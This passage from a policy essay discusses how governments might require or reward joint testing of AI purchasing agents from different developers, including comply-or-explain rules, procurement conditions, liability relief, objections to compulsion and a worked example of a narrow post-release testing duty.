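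Under a comply-or-explain rule, a developer would either publish the result of a joint test or say why it hadn't run one. A good reason would be that its agent can't place an order without a person's approval. The regulator needs the power to reject inadequate reasons, such as "We take safety seriously". The state laws already impose a similar but weaker requirement that developers describe how they use third parties to assess risk, which Latham & Watkins call a "self-described policy commitment". A specific question about other companies' agents would be harder to avoid, and answering it takes very little work.

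Purchasing conditions suit large buyers. A school district ordering 500 laptops has too little leverage to make a developer run a joint test, but a state that buys for a thousand districts could refuse any purchasing agent that hasn't been through one. The condition would also apply to foreign developers and companies that build products on open models, as long as they want the state's business. The federal government already attaches other conditions to AI contracts. According to Lau and colleagues, a June presidential memorandum directs agencies to drop vendors that repeatedly limit lawful government use of their tools. That condition could discourage safeguards, which is a reason to write any testing condition into law instead of leaving it to each administration.

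The early version of SB 813 shows how liability protection might work. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, a developer whose system passed certification would have had a defence against some civil claims. In the earlier example, each developer bears 4 of the losses that a test prevents. Lawsuits over failures that the test misses might still cost each of them 2. If running the test protected A and B from those lawsuits, their joint benefit would rise from 8 to 12, and they would pay for the test. But injured customers would lose 4 in compensation, and A and B would have less reason to look for the remaining faults.

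A grant of 3 would achieve the same thing without taking anything from the victims. But the government can't see how much of the loss each developer would bear. If the true figure is 6, the grant would pay A and B for a test they would have run anyway.

Governments can also reward testing by reducing other paperwork, as the EU does for companies that sign its code. SB 3444, another bill before the Illinois General Assembly, would treat a developer as meeting part of the law if it accepted the EU's safety requirements or signed a suitable agreement with a federal agency. A state could offer similar relief to developers that take part in joint tests. This costs taxpayers little, but the state needs a rule that it can safely relax.

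A public test facility is the best place to start. It can run the missing comparison between pairs of models from different developers and pairs from the same developer, using models that anyone can buy, and publish the result whether or not it supports further rules. The American testing centre could do this if it had the staff. A comply-or-explain rule would complement the facility, because the explanations would show which developers already test interactions. A mandate makes sense if the facility finds serious failures that only joint tests reveal, and developers then refuse access or leave the failures unfixed.

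### The dispute over compulsion

Dario Amodei, the best-known supporter of compulsory testing, runs Anthropic, one of the companies it would cover. According to Lau and colleagues, he proposed in June making third-party tests mandatory and letting governments block risky releases. He listed the dangers as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself, but didn't include ordinary commercial failures between agents. Anthropic can also afford such tests more easily than a start-up can.

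Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues more generally that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest participant, and that nobody enforces it. The weakest participant matters especially when models interact, because a careful developer's agent still has to deal with a careless developer's. Brookings wanted enforceable standards under government supervision, along with market rewards for companies that exceed them, and cited the bodies that set rules for American brokers and power grids. California's legislature reached a similar conclusion about transparency. SB 53 states that developers had begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

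Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, compare compulsory tests to crash tests for cars. They want regulators to measure how persistently and independently an agent pursues its goals, then cap that level for risky uses. Insurers could charge more for agents that score higher, much as car insurers once pushed for airbags. But the measurement is still a proposal, and Boddy and Joseph say it needs validation across different agents.

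The best argument against a duty today is that the testing methods are immature. If a legislature wrote the current tests into law, developers could spend years training for a poor test. A regulator can update a test more easily, so the statute should set the purpose of the test and leave the scenarios to the regulator. Qualified testers are also scarce. Latham & Watkins expects the Illinois audit rule to run into this shortage, because financial auditors lack expertise in AI safety and many safety researchers have never done an audit.

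Critics also fear that rules will protect large companies from smaller ones. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July arguing that restrictions on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would concentrate power in a few developers. The signatories were defending access to those models rather than objecting to joint tests, and several of them profit from wide use of open models. The worry is still reasonable, because a compliance team that costs $1 million a year takes 0.2% of a company's revenue if it earns $500 million, but 10% if it earns $10 million. Exempting companies below a revenue threshold removes most of that burden, although a small developer could still lose customers if buyers insisted on a test that only large companies had to take.

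Open-weight models cause a different problem for enforcement, because once a developer has published the weights, anyone can change the model, remove its safeguards and run it as an agent, and the developer can't recall it. Amodei wants testing for all "sufficiently capable" models, open or closed, but testing the original version gives little information about thousands of modified ones. Open models are, however, the easiest to include in a joint test, because the host can download them without asking anyone.

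Foreign developers are harder to regulate before a release than after it. An American regulator can't make a Chinese company hand over an unreleased model, but it can test the version on sale in the United States and impose requirements on the American businesses that use it. If a testing requirement applied only to American developers, their customers might switch to foreign agents that nobody had tested.

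People use national competition to argue both for and against federal rules. Latham & Watkins describe the Trump administration as hesitant to impose prescriptive regulation, and the June memorandum directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the lack of clear standards is the greater danger. After the export controls on Anthropic's models, he warned that "ad hoc executive actions" could make America lose its lead. Companies can't plan around a sudden order as they can around a published rule. Conflicting state rules would also slow them down. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) already calls the state laws a patchwork, though MultiState finds them nearly identical. A joint-testing requirement in one state would make them less alike.

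These objections are much stronger against a broad duty to test every model before release than against a narrow duty to test agents already on sale. Testing after release does not delay the release, requires no access to secret models, and can include foreign products.

### A narrow testing duty, worked through

A legislature that wanted such a duty for purchasing and sales agents could cover any developer with revenue above $500 million whose model runs agents that complete at least 100,000 transactions a month without a person's approval. The revenue test would exempt small companies, and the transaction test would exempt large ones whose models only chat. Online marketplaces could supply the transaction counts, because developers don't always know what their customers' agents buy. If four developers qualified, A to D, the host could add a popular open or foreign model as a fifth counterpart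 without imposing a duty on its developer.

Each developer would supply its agent, with its usual software, within 14 days of releasing a new model. The host would run each of the six mixed pairs 1,000 times, and each agent 1,000 times with a copy of itself. That comes to 10,000 runs, or $20,000 at the illustrative $2 per run used earlier. Writing scenarios and paying staff would cost more than the runs. Because testing would follow release, customers would use an untested combination for a few weeks. That seems acceptable for laptops, but it wouldn't be for agents that control a power grid.

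Smaller updates would trigger only a check of 100 runs per pair. If two or more failed, the host would repeat the full test. A pair with a true failure rate of 0.3% would cause a false alarm about 4% of the time, while the check would catch a pair that had started to fail in 5% of runs about 96% of the time. (Both figures assume that the runs are independent, so the check should use 100 different scenarios.)

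The regulator could host the tests or approve at least two outside hosts, so that one host's mistake doesn't affect every test. A legislature could copy Illinois's sensible rules for auditors, under which neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The hosts would use invented orders and keep the agents off the internet. They would also buy ordinary accounts and compare the agents on sale with those the developers supplied, in case a developer had prepared a special version for the test.

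The regulator would see every message and action, but no weights or hidden reasoning. A and B would each receive the records of failed runs that involved their own agent, for use only in fixing the failures. The public would see the failure rate for each pair and the versions tested, after the developers had had 30 days to respond. The developers wouldn't exchange anything with each other, which should avoid most of the competition-law risk.

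Suppose the regulator sets the pass mark at 10 failures in 1,000 runs. A's agent fails 5 times with a copy of itself, B's fails 7 times, and the mixed pair fails 30 times because of the two readings of "deadline". Neither developer has done anything wrong, so the regulator wouldn't fine them. It would give both 30 days to suggest a remedy, and if they disagreed, it could require every order to state the dispatch date and the arrival date. The host would then repeat the test.

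If the pair still failed, both agents would need a person's approval for any order above $10,000 until they passed. The district's order of 500 laptops at $350 each comes to $175,000, so it would need approval. The regulator would publish its reasons, and either developer could appeal. This would improve on the federal approval requirements of June, which Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, said were "always a secret, even to the administration itself".

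Fines would apply only to developers that refused to supply an agent, supplied a false one or ignored an order. Fining companies for every bad result would give them a reason to hide failures or argue about how the host counted them.

The duty would end after two years unless the legislature renewed it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and tests of interactions will probably become outdated sooner. The legislature should decide in advance what would justify renewal. It might require evidence that mixed pairs fail at least twice as often as pairs from one developer, or that a joint test found at least one serious failure that no other test had. One full round, with 6,000 mixed runs and 4,000 runs with copies, would usually distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, though less reliably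 if many runs share a scenario.

That comparison should use only each new model's first test. Developers would already have fixed the failures before later tests, so including those tests would make the mixed pairs look as safe as the others, and the legislature might end the duty because it had worked. If the first tests show no real difference, the legislature should let the duty lapse. The host could still check the most common pairs once a year with paid accounts, where the developers' terms allow it.
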